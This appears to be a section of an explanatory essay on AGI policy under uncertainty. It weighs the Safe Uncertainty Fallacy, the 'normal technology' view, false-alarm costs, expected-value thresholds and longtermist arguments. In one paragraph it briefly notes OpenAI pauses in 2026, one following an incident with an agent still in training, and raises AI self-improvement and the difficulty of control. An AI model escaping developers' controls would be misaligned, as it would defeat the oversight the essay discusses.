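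People with very different AGI forecasts support transparency rules, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. But Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on these. They think resilience is hard to achieve because Congress must fund it and many agencies must cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order.

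Measures that make sense under every forecast are easy to choose. It is harder to decide whether a government should stop companies from training larger models, because a ban could prevent enormous harm if AGI is near and cause a good deal of harm if it isn't.

### Why uncertainty is not safety

Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that there is nothing to worry about because nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what it will do (*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. They would have no idea what the aliens wanted, but that would be no reason to assume the aliens were harmless.

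Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can strengthen the case for preparing now. Suppose two forecasters both give 2060 as their median date, and delayed preparations would be ready at the end of 2036. One forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2050 and 2070, so she sees no chance of it arriving before those preparations are ready. The other spreads half of his probability evenly over the 34 years from 2027 to 2060, so he puts that chance at 50% × 10/34, or about 15%. This is enough to justify preparing now if the preventable loss is ten times the cost of preparing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* emphasises that a forecast such as Cotra's can be wrong in either direction.

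Alexander was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommended "radical agnosticism" in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the view that every specific scenario for AI is unlikely. But unlikely scenarios can add up to a much more likely outcome. If AI could cause a disaster in 100 different ways, each with a 0.2% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance of disaster would be 20%.

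Alexander also considers the argument that new inventions have never killed everyone, so AGI probably won't either. He answers that one could just as easily compare AGI to the arrival of more intelligent human species, which replaced earlier ones. Anyone who uses either comparison has to explain why it is the right one.

Cowen's case rests only partly on the fallacy. He expected great benefits from AI, thought that the stable world Americans were used to was ending anyway, and feared that China would take the lead if America slowed down. He also supported research on alignment, which aims to make AI do what people intend, and had funded some himself. These are legitimate considerations to weigh against the risk, but he never estimated how large that risk was.

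Alexander is wrong to say that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a ball would then give 50% to red, 50% to blue and 50% to green, which is impossible because the total exceeds 100%. Ignorance alone justifies neither a high nor a low probability of disaster, so it cannot justify emergency measures.

### The costs of a false alarm

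Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against emergency measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. They warn that drastic attempts to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they do not expect AI's abilities to stop improving. They think benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, so society has many chances to shape the results, however quickly the abilities improve.

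The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their account of jobs but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI's dangers could justify extraordinary rules, including barring companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Criminals can use AI before a whole industry has adopted it.

In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan say a measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies for what criminals might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They compare limits on AI to limits on nuclear weapons, which have required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and which work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent scarce material, and they say openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government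 that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore need ever stricter controls on what people could publish and build.

They also point to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

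The decision rule can include harm of this kind. If H is the harm that a measure does when AGI is not near, the measure is worthwhile only if

p × L > C + (1 − p) × H

If a precaution has a cost of 1, could prevent a loss of 10 and does a harm of 5 if AGI is far away, counting that harm raises the threshold for acting from 10% to 40%. If the preventable loss is 100, the threshold rises from 1% to about 6%, so someone who puts the probability of near-term AGI at 5% should now wait. DNA screening does little harm if AGI is far away, so its threshold hardly changes. A ban on publishing models could do a lot of harm, so it needs much stronger evidence.

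False alarms can do harm even if they don't lead to new laws. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of imminent AGI attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Frequent false warnings could also make people ignore a later one that is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about the drawbacks of controls, but less so when they argue that AI developers have little need for them. They wrote in a 2025 guide that keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard, which looks optimistic after OpenAI's pauses in 2026. One pause followed an incident with an agent that was still in training, so waiting to apply controls until people use a system can be too late.

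The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more fundamentally. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and then overcome the limits their argument relies on. If so, resilience built to withstand today's criminals might be of little use against a far more capable machine.

### Does a very large future settle the question?

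Longtermists think improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now because, if humanity survives, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today. Machine minds might wipe out humanity before those people are born, or keep one government or set of values in power over them indefinitely. If machines can have experiences, they might also become most of the future population, and their welfare would matter too.

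L can be enormous if the future could contain very many people. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then lower it by one in a trillion. If 10²⁴ future lives were at stake, that $100 would save a trillion lives on average, and even with 10¹⁴ it would save 100. Whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2150 makes little difference to this calculation, because almost all of the future would still lie ahead.

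Many philosophers distrust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by huge values. In a story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger promises Blaise Pascal an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise enough to make handing it over look like a good bet. One response is to ignore very small probabilities. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that refusing such bets means either giving up enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or ranking options inconsistently.

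The objection applies more to a single $100 donation than to the danger as a whole. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed eight billion people, that chance would amount to nearly ten million expected deaths. That is a good reason for governments to take precautions even if they give no weight to the distant future.

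Early action may also have no lasting effect. If later events have a 10% chance of undoing a safety rule each decade, the rule has a 73% chance of surviving for 30 years but only a 4% chance of surviving for 300. Preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects, but people may be unable to tell whether a particular project makes extinction less likely, as the mixed results of training AI on human judgements show.

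The philosopher David Thorstad has a further objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He argues that people who think humanity faces great danger in every century should put less value on reducing the danger in this one. Suppose each century of survival is worth v and carries a risk r of extinction. Humanity can then expect a future worth v/r if it survives this century, counting this century too. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is

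f × r × v/r = f × v

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century, because some later danger would probably end humanity soon afterwards.

Longtermists usually reply that the risk will fall once humanity gets through a dangerous period. If it fell from 20% this century to 0.1% a century in later centuries, removing this century's risk would be worth 0.2 × 1,000, or 200 centuries of human life. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and stay there. Some longtermists expect well-designed AGI to lower it. If they are right, the value of preventing an AI disaster depends partly on what AGI could later do about other dangers. Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that the far future outweighs everything else, but AI safety still matters because even one century of human life is worth a great deal.

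### If AGI is centuries away, or impossible

If AGI were centuries away, Ng's comparison with Mars would be good. Engineers could not design safeguards for machines based on unknown principles, and most rules that governments passed now would disappear before they were needed. Saving the money could make more sense. At 2% a year after inflation, $1 grows to about $52 in 200 years, so research today would have to be about 50 times as valuable per dollar as research then. But a fund might not survive that long. Paying a few people to watch for signs that AGI was closer than expected would also still be sensible.

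If AGI were impossible, the probability of a loss from it would be zero, so no loss, however large, would justify preparing for it. Longtermists who work on AGI would have reason to turn to dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the resilience measures would remain worthwhile, because less capable AI could still put large numbers of people out of work or help criminals break into a hospital's computers.

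The claimed proofs of impossibility are too weak to justify setting p at zero. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI is impossible or centuries away, and thinks that otherwise it has an even chance of arriving before preparations are finished, which makes their p 5%. Leaving aside any harm from a false alarm, they should still take a measure that costs 1 if it would prevent a loss of 100, but not if it would prevent a loss of only 10.
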